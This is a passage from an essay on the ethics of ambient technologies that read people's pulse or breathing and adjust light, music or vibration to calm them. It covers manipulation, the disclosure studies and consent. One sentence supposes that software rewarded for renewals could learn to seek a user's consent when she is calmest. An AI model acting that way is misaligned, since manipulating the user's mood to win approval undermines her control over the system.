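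If hiddenness doesn't define manipulation, the intention to lead someone into a mistake might. Klenk discusses the philosopher Robert Noggle, who holds this view and counts false beliefs, inappropriate desires and inappropriate emotions as mistakes. On this account, it matters whether the worker is right to be tense, which a pulse sensor can't detect. Calming her corrects a mistake if she is fretting over a typing error, but produces one if she has just learned that the company may miss its payroll and the aim is to keep her from asking questions.

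On Noggle's account, manipulation requires somebody who intends the mistake. Klenk thinks this misses automated influence, such as software that tests two versions of a website and keeps whichever sells more. The site's owner may never learn that the winning version tricks people. Klenk therefore proposes indifference as the test, so that influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect and the method wasn't chosen to reveal reasons to the person. A controller that settles on amber because amber lowers the pulse is manipulative by this test, even if nobody intends the person to make a mistake.

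Klenk's definition of manipulation may be too broad. A parent who sings a lullaby wants the child to sleep but gives the child no reasons to, so the lullaby would count as manipulation. Klenk can consistently reply that calling an influence manipulation doesn't settle whether it is wrong, but then designers can't use the term to decide what to avoid.

### Does the route into the mind matter?

The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, who argue that the law should protect the mind, instead distinguish between indirect and direct interventions. Indirect interventions reach a person through her senses, and her mind processes them like everything else she perceives. Direct interventions, such as drugs or electrical stimulation, act on the brain without passing through perception. Bublitz and Merkel consider direct interventions much harder to justify without permission, because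 the person has less control over their effects.

EarStreAM's spoken meditation is clearly indirect, since the wearer hears the words and can ignore them. SONA is direct because it stimulates a nerve through the ear. Light falls somewhere between. People see a white lamp without seeing how it affects their sleep. Bright bluish light makes them more alert and shifts their body clock through cells in the eye that contribute little to vision.

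The philosopher Neil Levy replies that how an intervention reaches a person matters less than its effect. Suppose a pill and a lamp each lower someone's pulse by six beats a minute and leave her equally drowsy. If secretly giving her the pill is wrong because it dulls her judgement, secretly using the lamp is wrong for the same reason. It would be a prejudice to think the pill worse only because it works inside the skull.

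Levy's argument is stronger when the effects are equal. They seldom are, because people can shut their eyes, take off headphones or walk out, but can't do the same with a pill they have swallowed. How an influence reaches a person is therefore a useful clue to how much control they have over it, but less so for ambient systems, whose designers try to affect people through the senses in ways they won't notice and so won't avoid.

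### Freedom in a room that responds

Two Dutch philosophers discussed smart rooms before anyone spoke of hypernudges. In *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence*, Brey (2006) starts from the industry's paradoxical promise that people will gain control over their surroundings by handing control to machines. Brey accepts that this can happen, because a room that regulates its own heating frees its occupant for things she cares about more.

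Brey then lists four ways a person can lose control. The system may misjudge what she wants. It may judge correctly but still leave her feeling that she has to negotiate with her own furniture. It may serve someone else's interests, or it may collect information that others use against her. Better technology would solve at most the first problem, and Brey expects it to create another. As the system's reasoning gets more complicated, she becomes less able to check it, until she has to choose between distrusting the machine and distrusting herself. In workplaces the employer usually owns the system, so Brey expects it to follow the organization's idea of what people need. He cites a proposal that such systems should at least have manual overrides.

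*Ambient Intelligence and Persuasive Technology* (Verbeek, 2009) discusses technologies such as homes that adjust the lighting to people's moods. Following Michel Foucault, Verbeek describes freedom as the ability to form a relationship to such influences, by understanding them and deciding how to live with them. He thinks it is a mistake to look for freedom in the absence of influence, because roads, telephones and speed bumps have always shaped what people do. His best example is a trial in Tilburg, where a device stopped cars from exceeding the speed limit. The device took an option away, yet many drivers came to like it because they settled into a calmer way of driving.

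Verbeek's claim that influence is inevitable has the same weakness as Sunstein's, since nobody had to build the speed limiter. But his account of freedom is more demanding than it first appears, because it requires that people be able to take a stance towards the technology that influences them. The Tilburg drivers could do this because they knew the device was there, whereas someone who doesn't know that her lamp follows her pulse can't.

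### Three cases

The accounts are easiest to compare on particular systems.

- **Sunrise lamp.** A woman sets her bedside lamp to brighten slowly from 6:30, so that she wakes gently at 7:00.
- **Office lights.** An employer hands out wristbands as part of a health scheme, and dims the ceiling lights whenever several workers' pulses rise. They can see the lights change, but nobody has told them why.
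- **Slowing music.** A listener opens a music app for entertainment. The app follows her breathing through her earphones and gradually lowers the tempo until she breathes more slowly. It doesn't mention this.

| Question | Sunrise lamp | Office lights | Slowing music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do all options stay open? | Yes | Yes, if workers can turn the lights up | Yes |
| Does her own judgement stay in charge? | Yes, through her decision the night before | No | No |
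| Could a watchful person spot each use? | Yes | The dimming, but not the trigger | Probably not |
| Could she easily resist? | Not while asleep | Doubtful | No answer if she has no view on her breathing |
| Does it keep adjusting to her data? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the influence hidden? | No | Its purpose is | Yes |
| Does it aim at a mistake? | No | Only if the employer wants to quiet justified worry | Not as described |
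| Is it indifferent to giving reasons? | Yes, read literally | Yes | Yes |
| Does it reach the brain directly? | No | No | No |
| Who gains control? | The sleeper | The employer | The app's maker |
| Can she take a stance towards it? | Yes | Only after someone explains it | Only after someone explains it |

Whether options stay open is the least useful question, because all three systems can pass that test, and so can much behaviour that people would resent. Asking whether an influence is direct doesn't separate the cases either. Levy's approach can't settle the cases from a description alone, because it depends on how each system affects people's thinking.

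The sunrise lamp is the least objectionable of the three, yet it does badly on any test based only on the moment of influence. At 6:40 the sleeper can't notice the light, weigh it or resist it. The lamp is acceptable because she is both operator and occupant, and she decided to use it the evening before. Olivieri distinguishes such self-imposed technologies from those that third parties impose. A test of manipulation therefore has to consider a person's earlier decisions. It also has to limit how much those decisions can cover, which is a question about consent.

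The accounts differ most over the office lights. If the employer put up a notice explaining the wristbands and the dimming, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would no longer have hidden influence to object to, and Bovens's watchful worker could now recognize each use of the lights. Klenk's verdict would stay the same because the lights would still give nobody a reason to be calm, and Brey's would too because the employer would still set the goal.

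*The Power to Nudge* sets out a related objection to nudging by governments. If citizens can't control how officials nudge them, officials hold an uncontrolled power over them, however kindly they use it. The same objection applies to employers, and a notice only informs workers about the power. To meet the objection, workers would need some say over the goal, or a switch that works and that nobody penalizes them for using.

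Telling the listener would make a much bigger difference with the music. People can control their breathing at will, unlike their heartbeat, so a listener who knew the tempo was affecting her breathing could easily ignore it, and she has no boss who might object. If the music still works on someone who knows about this effect, a one-line notice on the screen would make the app much like the lamps that DeLight's participants willingly used to guide their breathing.

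## Do the effects survive telling people about them?

Only an experiment can show whether the music would still slow the listener's breathing after she had read such a notice. If the effect depends on her not knowing about it, the app's maker can't both inform her and help her. If it doesn't, the maker can tell her without losing the effect, and can easily answer the complaint about hidden influence.

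Knowing about the system could even strengthen its effect, since a person might follow the tempo on purpose or feel calmer because she expects to. An effect that depends on people not knowing about it is also unlikely to last, because people who live with a system for months talk to each other and work out what it does.

### Music that breathes

In *Engineering Music to Slow Breathing and Invite Relaxed Physiology* (2019), Leslie, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested music much like that app's on 19 people. Its loudness swelled and faded like breathing. One version swelled six times a minute for everyone. Another swelled at 75% of the listener's usual breathing rate, so someone who took 16 breaths a minute heard 12 swells a minute. The third followed the listener's breathing as it happened.

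The listeners did a reaction test 40 times in each seven-minute block. Each time, they heard a warning sound, waited four and a half seconds for a harsh buzz, then hit a key as fast as they could. The first block had no music, and the other three each had a different version of the music, in random order.

People breathed more slowly with every version than in silence (p = 0.007 for six swells a minute, p = 0.002 for the music that followed the breath, and p < 0.001 for the personalized tempo). Skin conductance also fell relative to silence with the personalized tempo (p = 0.038). Heart rate variability did not change significantly, and the paper reports no ratings of how calm people felt.

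The experimenters told participants that the music was there to relieve boredom, and that the sensors would show how focused attention affects the body. They revealed the real purpose afterwards. Leslie and colleagues call this deception necessary because informed participants might have deliberately matched their breathing to the music. That is a good reason to use deception when isolating the automatic effect, but it doesn't show that the effect depends on deception. Informed listeners might well have slowed their breathing more.

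Every participant heard the same cover story, so the study can't show whether telling them the truth would have changed the results. The researchers also didn't ask afterwards whether anyone had guessed the truth, which they list as a limitation.

The evidence that the music slowed breathing at all is weaker than it looks from the p-values. Silence always came first, so people's breathing may have slowed because they got used to the buzzer. No block had music without swells, so any pleasant music might have had the same effect. The analysis also treats 76 block averages (19 people × 4 blocks) as if they came from 76 different people.

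Leslie and colleagues conclude that personalizing the music made it significantly more effective, but they compared each version only with silence, not with the others. A smaller p-value doesn't show a larger effect. The version that did best used the breathing sensor only to set a tempo beforehand, so its success isn't evidence for a closed loop.

BrightBeat, an earlier MIT project, gives computer users visuals and sounds that pulse like their own breathing, but more slowly. *BrightBeat* (Ghandeharioun and Picard, 2017) reports a randomized trial in which 32 people used the system or a placebo during work tasks. The system slowed users' breathing, and they said they felt calmer and more focused and wanted to use it again. Ghandeharioun's 2016 thesis, which has the same name, reports similar results from 54 users across several studies.

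Users could mistake BrightBeat's rhythm for their own breathing. A comparison with a placebo tests whether the rhythm works, but it can't separate people who make that mistake from people who know the rhythm is slower than their breath. The cues were visible and audible, though, so the benefit didn't depend on the system being undetectable.

MIT Media Lab's *BrainBeat*, the project page for the breathing music, gives another reason to doubt that secrecy is essential. According to the page, cues that people notice can already encourage healthy breathing. The team, which had workplaces and hospitals in mind, wanted "subliminal encouragement" so that the music wouldn't interrupt anyone's work. But a system can be unobtrusive without being secret, since a worker may know what her music does and still forget about it while she writes a report.

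### A false pulse on the wrist

Secrecy matters more for devices that imitate a heartbeat. EmotionCheck, a wristband that Jean Costa and colleagues built at Cornell, taps the wearer's wrist at a slow, steady rate. If she mistakes the taps for her own pulse, she may conclude that she is calm.

*Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a test on 67 students who had to give a presentation. One group felt no vibration, one felt their real heartbeat, and two felt a vibration at 60 beats a minute. Only one of those last two groups was told that the vibration was their heartbeat. Students who believed this reported less anxiety than those who felt no vibration (p = 0.014) and those who felt their real heartbeat (p = 0.018). The unexplained vibration did not keep anxiety low.

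Unlike the music study, this one varies what people believe while keeping the vibration the same. The results suggest that the wristband works by misleading people about their own bodies, and that telling them the truth would remove the benefit. If so, informed consent and effectiveness conflict.

There are two reasons to hesitate. First, Sun and colleagues list no significant difference between the explained and unexplained vibrations, only between the explained vibration and the two remaining conditions. With about 17 students in each group, the test could have missed a useful effect of the unexplained vibration. Second, no group heard the truth, which is that the rhythm is slower than the wearer's pulse and is there to steady her. The students who got no explanation were therefore not informed users.

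A wearer who has been told about the device might still feel it as her pulse. In the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Cornell researchers create mental health personal aid*, Costa says wearers get this impression when they are "not really thinking about it". If the impression persists after people know what causes it, as an optical illusion does, telling them might not weaken the effect much.

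Older experiments with false bodily feedback gave mixed results. The psychologist Valins had men look at photographs of women while listening to recorded heartbeats. The beats changed the men's ratings if they thought they were hearing their own hearts, but had almost no effect if they thought the sounds were noise. But when Parkinson and Colgan played men a tone that supposedly tracked skin conductance, it significantly affected ratings only among those who believed it was a neutral sound and had been told to ignore it. Sun and colleagues count five studies in which telling people the signal was their own strengthened the effect or was essential to it, and two in which it did neither.

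True feedback can also help. Sun and colleagues describe an experiment in which 54 students with a fear of enclosed spaces spent half an hour in a small chamber. Those who heard tones that followed their real heart rate were less afraid afterwards than those who heard evenly paced tones or no tones.

### The device that claimed to measure blood pressure

Another wristband, doppel, seems to contradict EmotionCheck. In *The calming effect of a new wearable device during the anticipation of public speech* (2017), Azevedo, Bennett and colleagues gave 52 people five minutes to prepare a talk for strangers about the use of animals in research. The band produced a heartbeat-like double tap, about 20% slower than the wearer's resting pulse, for 25 people and was off for the other 27.

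Both groups believed that the band measured blood pressure. The experimenter had told them that they might feel some vibration and that this was normal. Nobody expressed suspicion when asked about it later.

| | Vibration on | Vibration off |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before, 20 to 80 | 30.2 | 33.1 |
| Anxiety after preparing the talk | 38.1 | 47.0 |
| Increase | 7.9 | 13.9 |

The difference between the increases just reached significance (p = 0.047). Skin conductance also rose less with the vibration (p = 0.027), but heart rate did not differ (p = 0.50). Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes doppel, so an independent replication would be useful.

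If these results hold up, a slow rhythm can calm people who haven't been told it is their heartbeat. EmotionCheck's unexplained vibration did not calm people. Perhaps doppel's double tap and personal tempo felt more like a pulse, so wearers assumed it was their own without being told. Or one of the results may be due to chance, which is plausible with groups this small.

Both groups in the doppel trial held the same false belief about the device, so the trial does not isolate the effect of belief. It compared vibration with no vibration, and any gentle buzzing might have distracted people from the talk. The result also doesn't transfer directly to customers, because the participants didn't know what the device was for. Buyers of the commercial version do know, since they measure their resting pulse in an app and choose the speed of the taps themselves.

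### Whose heartbeat is it?

In *Exploring the Emotional Effects of Enhanced Interoception via Heartbeat-Synchronized Haptic Feedback*, Kim, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) came closer to telling people the truth. Interoception is the sense of what is happening inside one's body. The MIT researchers wanted to know whether feeling one's real heartbeat more clearly helps to control fear.

The study analysed data from 26 of the 30 people recruited. Each participant watched horror and comedy clips in three blocks while wearing a smartwatch. The watch tapped out the wearer's own heartbeat in one block, tapped out a recording of someone else's in another, and did nothing in the third. A facilitator told participants that the vibration matched their real heartbeat and would help them tune in to their bodies, but it did not match in the block that used the recording.

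The feedback did not significantly change how much the clips disturbed people overall. The researchers then looked for differences between types of people. Those who said they often calm themselves by attending to their bodies seemed less disturbed by the horror clips with their own heartbeat than with the recording. The p-value for this pattern is 0.006 in the text but 0.02 in one of the tables, and the table's value rises to 0.13 after correction for the number of patterns tested, so the pattern is a hypothesis to test in another study.

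People received the same explanation for both kinds of taps, so the study can compare the effects of a true signal with those of a false one. It can't show what the explanation contributed, because everyone received it and nobody learned that some of the taps came from a stranger. In both conditions, the researchers also kept asking how the vibration compared with the wearer's own heartbeat, which encouraged people to notice a mismatch.

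The three wristbands differed in rhythm as well as honesty, so comparing them doesn't show that the effect shrinks as honesty grows. Kim and colleagues used real heart rates, which speed up during a frightening film, whereas the other two devices supplied a slow rhythm. A fast pulse that people can feel may remind them that they are scared.

### Disclosed nudges and honest placebos

Researchers have tested disclosure far more thoroughly for nudges than for ambient systems. Bovens, who wanted people to be able to spot each use of a nudge, also suspected that nudges "work best in the dark". In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) pooled 117 effects from 23 publications that compared a nudge with and without a message disclosing it. On average, disclosure made people somewhat more likely to do what the nudge encouraged, but it had no clear effect on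 their perceptions and intentions.

Michaelsen and Sunstein, whom Bruns and colleagues quote, say that the evidence has falsified Bovens's conjecture for default options. Bruns and colleagues are more careful, because only two of the studies took place in the field and most had no group without a nudge. Without such a group, it is hard to tell whether the nudge had an effect that disclosure could weaken. In the few studies that had one, disclosure did not significantly strengthen or weaken the effect.

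The larger problem with applying these results to ambient systems is that 88% of the effects concern defaults. A default implies a recommendation, which an explanation can strengthen, but a calming lamp doesn't imply one. A message such as "This light is amber because your pulse is high" might even worry people.

The nudge experiments are a fair guide to notifications, where a phone can show its owner why it is holding messages and the owner can agree or refuse. They may also be somewhat relevant to breathing, which people can control at will. They are a poor guide to light that acts on the body clock, because its effect doesn't depend on a decision.

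The other natural comparison is with open-label placebos, which are pills or procedures with no active ingredient, given to people who know that. In *Effects of open-label placebos in clinical trials*, von Wernsdorff, Loef and colleagues (2021) pooled trials that compared them with no treatment. In a larger analysis of 60 randomized trials and 4,554 people, Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues (2025) found an average benefit of 0.35 standard deviations across various health outcomes. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average person given an open-label placebo does better than about 64% of those given nothing.

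Anxiety scores after the task in the doppel trial had a standard deviation of about 11, so a benefit of that size would be roughly 4 points, compared with 6 for the vibration. An honest explanation with some encouragement might therefore provide a good part of a calming device's benefit without deceiving anyone.

EmotionCheck shows a limit of the comparison with placebos. People who take an honest placebo can still believe, correctly, that placebos help some patients, but a wearer who knows her heart is beating 90 times a minute can't also believe that it is beating 60 times. Placebo research gives reason to hope that effects will survive disclosure when they depend on expecting to feel better, but much less reason when they depend on a mistaken belief about one's own body.

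### Existence, goal and action

Bruns and colleagues note that telling people about a nudge can mean telling them that it exists, what it aims to do, how it works or who is behind it. For an ambient system, it helps to separate knowing that the system exists, knowing its goal, and noticing each action it takes.

A worker can have any of these without the others. She may have read that the building has "adaptive lighting" but not know that it is meant to lower her pulse. She may see the lamp turn amber every afternoon and think the wiring is faulty. Or she may have set the goal herself but never notice the lamp changing, because it fades too slowly.

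In all the music and heartbeat experiments, participants knew equipment was present and could hear, see or feel what it did. The deceptions were about its purpose or whose body the rhythm came from. None of these experiments tested equipment that acts too gradually to notice, as many ambient systems aim to do.

This is encouraging for the worker who set the goal herself. If the changes are too slow for her to notice, she can't resist them or play along, so knowing about the system in general may not make each fade less effective. Bovens would still object that she can't spot each use, and whether she can agree to that in advance is a question about consent. The prediction could also be wrong, because she might spend the first week watching the lamp for changes.

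### A trial that would settle it

A good test would vary these kinds of awareness separately. It would need a different group for each, because people can't forget on request what they've been told. Suppose researchers play breathing-paced music in an office. One group learns only that sensors are recording, and agrees to hear the full purpose at the end. A second group also learns that the music responds to the sensors, and a third learns all this and that the music is meant to slow their breathing.

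Within each group, the software randomly either slows the swells or keeps the loudness steady in each half-hour period. In half the periods of each kind, a chime signals that the music may have changed, which draws attention to any change without altering it. At random moments, the software prompts people to report whether the swells have slowed. People who can't tell will be right about half the time.

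The results might look like this (the numbers are invented, in breaths per minute).

| What the group knows | Steady music | Slowing music | Effect of slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors are recording | 16.0 | 14.8 | −1.2 |
| The music responds to the sensors | 15.9 | 14.7 | −1.2 |
| The music aims to slow their breathing | 15.0 | 14.2 | −0.8 |

Here, knowing the goal reduces the music's own effect by a third. Yet the informed group breathes the slowest, because expectation and effort slow their breathing even when the music is steady. A scientist studying automatic responses would say disclosure had weakened the effect, but an operator who wanted people to breathe slowly would have no reason to hide the goal. The researchers would also need to collect ratings of calm, since informed people might breathe slowly but find the effort tiresome.

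Research on false pulses still needs a group that feels the vibration and is told, "This rhythm is slower than your heartbeat, and many people find it steadying." Researchers would compare this group with people who believe the rhythm is their own pulse, and with people who get the honest explanation but no vibration. The second comparison matters because the explanation alone could act as an open-label placebo.

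Such trials have to be large. With one measurement per person, it takes about 125 people split into two groups for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. Detecting that disclosure halves this effect takes about 2,000 people in four groups, with and without the device and with and without disclosure. Measuring each person many times, as the office trial does, would greatly reduce that number. In a small trial, a finding of "no significant difference" between informed and uninformed people would be nearly worthless, so the researchers should say in advance how much of the effect must remain for them to call it intact.

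The trial should also run for several weeks. Before revealing anything, the researchers should ask the uninformed group what they think the music is doing. If half of them have guessed by the third week and still breathe more slowly when the swells slow down, the effect probably doesn't depend much on secrecy.

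## What would valid consent to such a system require?

Even the least informed group in that trial would agree to definite terms: sensors will record them for a few weeks, and they will hear the full purpose at the end. Using a lamp at home has no set end date, and after a year of learning the lamp may behave in ways that neither its owner nor its maker foresaw. The owner's consent on the first day may not cover that behavior.

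Medical ethics has the most developed account of valid consent. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 book, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp list five elements that most writers accept: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. They think consent itself requires what they call authorization, which is more than going along with a doctor's orders. The patient must use her own authority to give the doctor permission, knowing that she takes on some responsibility for the result.

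They distinguish it from consent that only satisfies an institution's rules. They describe a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient had not. Ticking "I agree" in a lamp's app is often this weaker kind of consent.

### The conditions applied to a lamp

Disclosure requires the maker to tell the buyer that the lamp reads her pulse and tries to lower it, that its methods will change as it learns, and who sets its goal. Faden and Beauchamp point out that disclosure is only a means to understanding, so an engineer who built the lamp could consent without anyone telling her anything.

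Understanding is harder to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how people in medical trials often believe that the trial exists for their own benefit, even after a clear explanation. A lamp's owner might similarly assume that whatever lowers her pulse is good for her. The maker could check her understanding by asking her to predict what the lamp will do after she drinks three cups of coffee. If she says it will probably dim, she has understood that the sensor registers a faster pulse whatever the cause.

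A user's consent is voluntary only if she can refuse without losing something she needs. If headphones cancelled noise only while their pulse sensor was on, anyone who works in a noisy room would be under pressure to accept the sensor. Pressure from employers and carers raises further problems.

Capacity to consent depends on the task and can change over time. Someone may be able to choose a lamp's colour but unable to judge what a learning program might do to her sleep. The people most likely to want a calming lamp are often under stress, so the maker should ask for permission when they are calm.

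Silence counts as authorization only when a shared convention gives it that meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient who silently lets a nurse approach with a syringe. Her silence counts as consent because both of them know what it means in a clinic. No such convention exists for lamps that regulate physiology, so a person who sees her lamp turn amber and does nothing has not authorized the system to manage her pulse.

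### Being measured and being changed

Consent always applies to an action as described, so a person who lets a wristband record her pulse for a health scheme has not agreed to let the ceiling lights lower it. Steinert and Friedrich (2019) make a similar distinction in *Wired Emotions* for devices that read emotions from the brain. They treat monitoring, influencing and directly stimulating a person's feelings as separate ethical problems.

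A person may agree to be measured but not influenced, or the reverse. A runner may want her watch to record her heartbeat without acting on it, while someone with a sunrise lamp may want the light to affect her but not want to be measured. A system that learns also needs permission to use a person's reactions to change the rule it follows.

| Permission | What the lamp may do | What happens if she withdraws it |
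|---|---|---|
| Measure | Read and store her pulse | The lamp works from a timer or switch |
| Act | Change the light in response | The lamp stays at the level she sets |
| Learn | Revise its rule using her reactions | The lamp keeps its present rule |

With a single "I agree" button, she has to accept all three or none. Separate switches would let her keep a rule she likes and stop the lamp from revising it. They would also prevent the maker from assuming that she agrees to be changed because she agreed to be measured.

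### Approving a rule that will change

The owner of a lamp can consent to a policy without approving a list of every future action. Faden and Beauchamp say that people can authorize broadly, by setting guidelines, or narrowly, by permitting one defined procedure. They even allow that a patient could autonomously let her doctor make all the decisions about her treatment.

If the policy is learned, though, she approves only a method for producing rules, and the number of rules it could produce is enormous. Suppose the lamp has 50 settings and distinguishes 12 situations, made up of three pulse ranges at four times of day. The number of possible policies is

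50¹² ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰

A user doesn't need to review every policy that assigns one of 50 settings to each of 12 situations, and nobody could. If she would accept any of the settings in any of the situations, she has in a sense accepted every such policy. If she dislikes some settings, she can remove them until only acceptable ones remain.

This only works for one action at a time. She might accept amber light for an hour but not for six. She might also accept each small dimming, but forty of them would leave her in the dark. The limits she approves must therefore cover totals and rates of change as well as single settings, for example no more than two hours of amber a day. Her doctor would notice such things without a rule, because a doctor with general permission still has to judge what the patient would want, whereas a controller applies only the limits someone has written down.

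### Asking too often and saying too much

The alternative of asking her each time is impractical. A lamp that adjusts itself once a minute makes 480 changes in an eight-hour day. If it gave her eight seconds to respond each time, as Amazon's Alexa does when it asks for permission aloud, answering would take up to 64 minutes a day. The interruptions would also keep the lamp from calming her.

Frequent requests also make consent worse. *Beyond the EULA* (Hutton and Henderson, 2017) cites Friedman and colleagues, who warn that more information and more requests can frustrate people into careless decisions. For *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, Seymour, Coté and Such (2023) asked experts from universities, industry and the public sector what spoken consent to voice assistants should require. One of the main themes was keeping the number of decisions small.

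A single request at the start has to carry more information, and people don't read long notices. Hutton and Henderson describe a study in which every participant accepted a social network's terms, which included handing over their first-born child. They also cite an estimate that privacy policies take ten minutes each to read, on average. A short notice for the lamp might read:

> This lamp measures your pulse and dims when your pulse is high. It will often dim when you aren't stressed. It learns what lowers your pulse, so it may behave differently next month. A lower pulse doesn't always mean that you feel better or work better. The lamp won't go darker than the level you set. The switch on the base turns everything off.

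Most people could read this disclosure in half a minute, but it omits who stores the data, how long the system keeps learning and how the light might affect sleep. What it may omit depends on the standard of disclosure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three legal standards for what doctors must disclose: what professionals usually mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what the particular patient would want to know. Under the third standard, someone who gets migraines should be told about flicker, even though most buyers don't care about it.

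According to the encyclopedia, Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill take a more relaxed view, arguing that patients don't need to hear every risk in advance as long as they can easily get the information if they suspect abuse. A short notice with the details one tap away would satisfy them. But people who don't notice what a lamp is doing have little reason to suspect abuse, so the maker of an ambient system should put more in the notice than this argument requires of a doctor.

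### One week under the lamp

The fourth difficulty would remain even with a perfect notice. The lamp is supposed to change how its owner feels, and how she feels affects whether she wants to keep it.

For example, Marta is a translator who works at home and bought the lamp herself. She wants to feel less tense, but her output can't fall far below her usual 11 pages a day. Every evening at six, the app prompts her to choose whether to keep the lamp running.

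| Day | Light | Pages | Answer at six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Amber from noon | 9 | Yes |
| Tuesday | Amber from noon | 8 | Yes |
| Wednesday | Amber from noon | 8 | Yes |
| Thursday | White all day, connection lost | 11 | App offline |
| Friday | Amber from noon | 8 | Yes |

On Thursday evening she is tense. She adds up her pages, sees how many she has lost because of the lamp, and decides to return it at the weekend. On Friday at six she looks at the same figures, but they no longer bother her, and she taps "yes".

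Marta's calm on Friday is partly good evidence about the lamp, since she bought it to feel calm and it seems to be working. But calm may also make the lost pages seem unimportant, whether or not they matter. Asking her to rate something unrelated, such as her phone contract, could help separate these effects. If amber evenings raise her rating of the lamp by 2 points out of 10 and her rating of the phone contract by 1.5, most of the rise in the lamp's rating is probably due to good mood.

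Thursday's Marta isn't necessarily right. Tension can make people too harsh, and her judgment under white light is neither neutral nor more truly her own. She might also reasonably decide, on reflection, that calm afternoons are worth giving up 15 pages a week.

Faden and Beauchamp describe competence as a continuum with a cut-off. Someone in an acute manic phase, for example, may be unable to consent then but able to at other times. Marta is far above any sensible cut-off on both evenings, so tests of capacity don't help here. Her case fits better under another of their conditions, that a person should decide substantially free of control by others. A slight change of mood is not control in that sense, but the lamp does influence each renewal of its own permission. A maker who rewarded the software for renewals would make this much worse, since it could learn to request renewal when she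 is calmest.

### Three remedies tested on Marta's week

Marta could switch the lamp off for a while before deciding whether to keep using it. Some hospitals and states require a waiting period between asking for consent and starting treatment, and hers would come before continuing it. If she left the lamp off on Saturday and Sunday, then looked at her page counts and decided on Sunday evening, the light would no longer be calming her when she made the decision.

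The break should last until her mood has stopped changing. Her pulse may settle within minutes, but an effect on her sleep could take days to fade. If she has come to depend on the lamp, she may also feel worse in the first days without it than she did before she bought it, and a decision made then would be biased towards keeping it. The break should also include working days, since she would learn little from a quiet Sunday about how tense she gets when translating. The lamp should stay off unless she turns it back on, so that forgetting to decide doesn't count as consent.

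A break from the lamp removes its immediate effect on her mood, but if months of use have changed what she wants, the break doesn't undo that change.

Limits set in advance deal with this better. Before the first day, Marta could have told the app to stop the lamp if she translated fewer than 50 pages in a week. She translated 44, so the app would have stopped the lamp on Friday even though she had answered "yes" four times. Such a limit works because she sets it before the lamp can affect her.

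Such commitments are called Ulysses contracts. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. In psychiatry, a person with recurring episodes of illness may authorize treatment that she expects to refuse during the next episode. But she may refuse for a good reason that she didn't foresee.

Marta's limit is much easier to defend because it restricts the lamp, not her. If it stops the lamp by mistake, perhaps because that week's text was unusually hard, she loses a few calm afternoons and can restart it. A contract that kept the lamp running after she said "no" would override a refusal by a capable adult. In medical ethics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a substantial intervention becomes impermissible when a capable patient changes her mind, however often she agreed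 before. It adds that a "no" can count even from someone who lacks the information or capacity to give a valid "yes".

People who do want to bind themselves could use milder versions. Someone who works too late could set her lamp to dim at eleven and to wait ten minutes before brightening at her request, so that she can still override it, but not on impulse.

The third remedy is a regular check by a trusted second person. Marta's sister, who lives elsewhere and so isn't under the lamp's light, could look at the page counts once a month and ask whether the lamp is worth it. She might also notice on the phone that Marta sounds flat. A partner who shares the room would be a poorer choice, because the lamp may be affecting both of them.

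But the sister can't feel what Marta feels, and she may prefer a sister who complains less. She also has to see private data to do the job. Seymour and colleagues report that about half of users in a study of delegating consent decisions to third parties still wanted to decide for themselves. It seems best to let the second person pause the lamp or ask for a review, but not consent on Marta's behalf.

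Of the three, limits help Marta most because they don't depend on anyone's mood on Friday. However, she has to know in advance what might go wrong. She thought of pages, but if the lamp had instead made her stop phoning friends, probably only a break or her sister would have revealed it.

### Asking again when something changes

Researchers in ubiquitous computing, which spreads computers through everyday surroundings, have worried about consent for years. *An emerging tool kit for attaining informed consent in UbiComp* (Moran, Luger and Rodden, 2014) calls existing consent methods "outdated and inappropriate" for such systems. Luger and Rodden had earlier described consent as "stretched thin to the point of breaking", according to *Contextual Consent* (2017).

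Seymour and colleagues also interviewed experts and found two views of what consent is for. Some experts saw it as a contract between users and manufacturers, while others connected it with people's rights and freedom to decide who gets access to them. If consent is a contract, Marta has finished consenting once she accepts the terms. On the second view, she keeps deciding for as long as the lamp is there, which suits a lamp that keeps changing. The researchers mention a practical version of this idea, borrowed from BDSM communities, in which devices periodically ask whether things are still going as the person expected.

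Dynamic consent lets participants review and change their permissions over time. Jane Kaye and colleagues developed it for medical research, where new uses for samples and data keep appearing after people have signed a form. Dynamic consent can create another stream of requests, so Hutton and Henderson use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that each setting has its own norms about sharing information. If a change breaks those norms, the people collecting the data should ask for consent again.

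A lamp could apply the same principle to its behaviour. It should ask again before using a new sensor, goal or recipient for the data, and also when its rule has moved far from the one Marta approved. A simple measure of that distance is

D = Σ p(s) × |b<sub>now</sub>(s) − b<sub>approved</sub>(s)|

where p(s) is the share of the day she spends in situation s, and b is the brightness the lamp chooses there. Suppose her pulse is normal for 60% of the day, raised for 30% and high for 10%. She approved brightness levels of 100%, 90% and 70%, and the lamp now uses 90%, 70% and 40%.

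D = 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 15 percentage points

If she had set the threshold at 10, the lamp would have to show her the change and ask for her approval. She might get a few requests a month instead of hundreds a day. But if each approval resets the comparison, five approvals could leave her room 50 points darker than the room she first accepted, without any single step seeming large. Each request should therefore also show her the original rule.

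### Contracts and shared goals

Some proposals focus on the terms of the agreement. Reynolds and Picard (2004), in *Affective Sensors, Privacy, and Ethical Contracts*, start from the idea that designers build moral decisions into a device, such as which emotions it detects and who sees the results. They want designers to state these decisions in an "ethical contract" that users can accept or reject.

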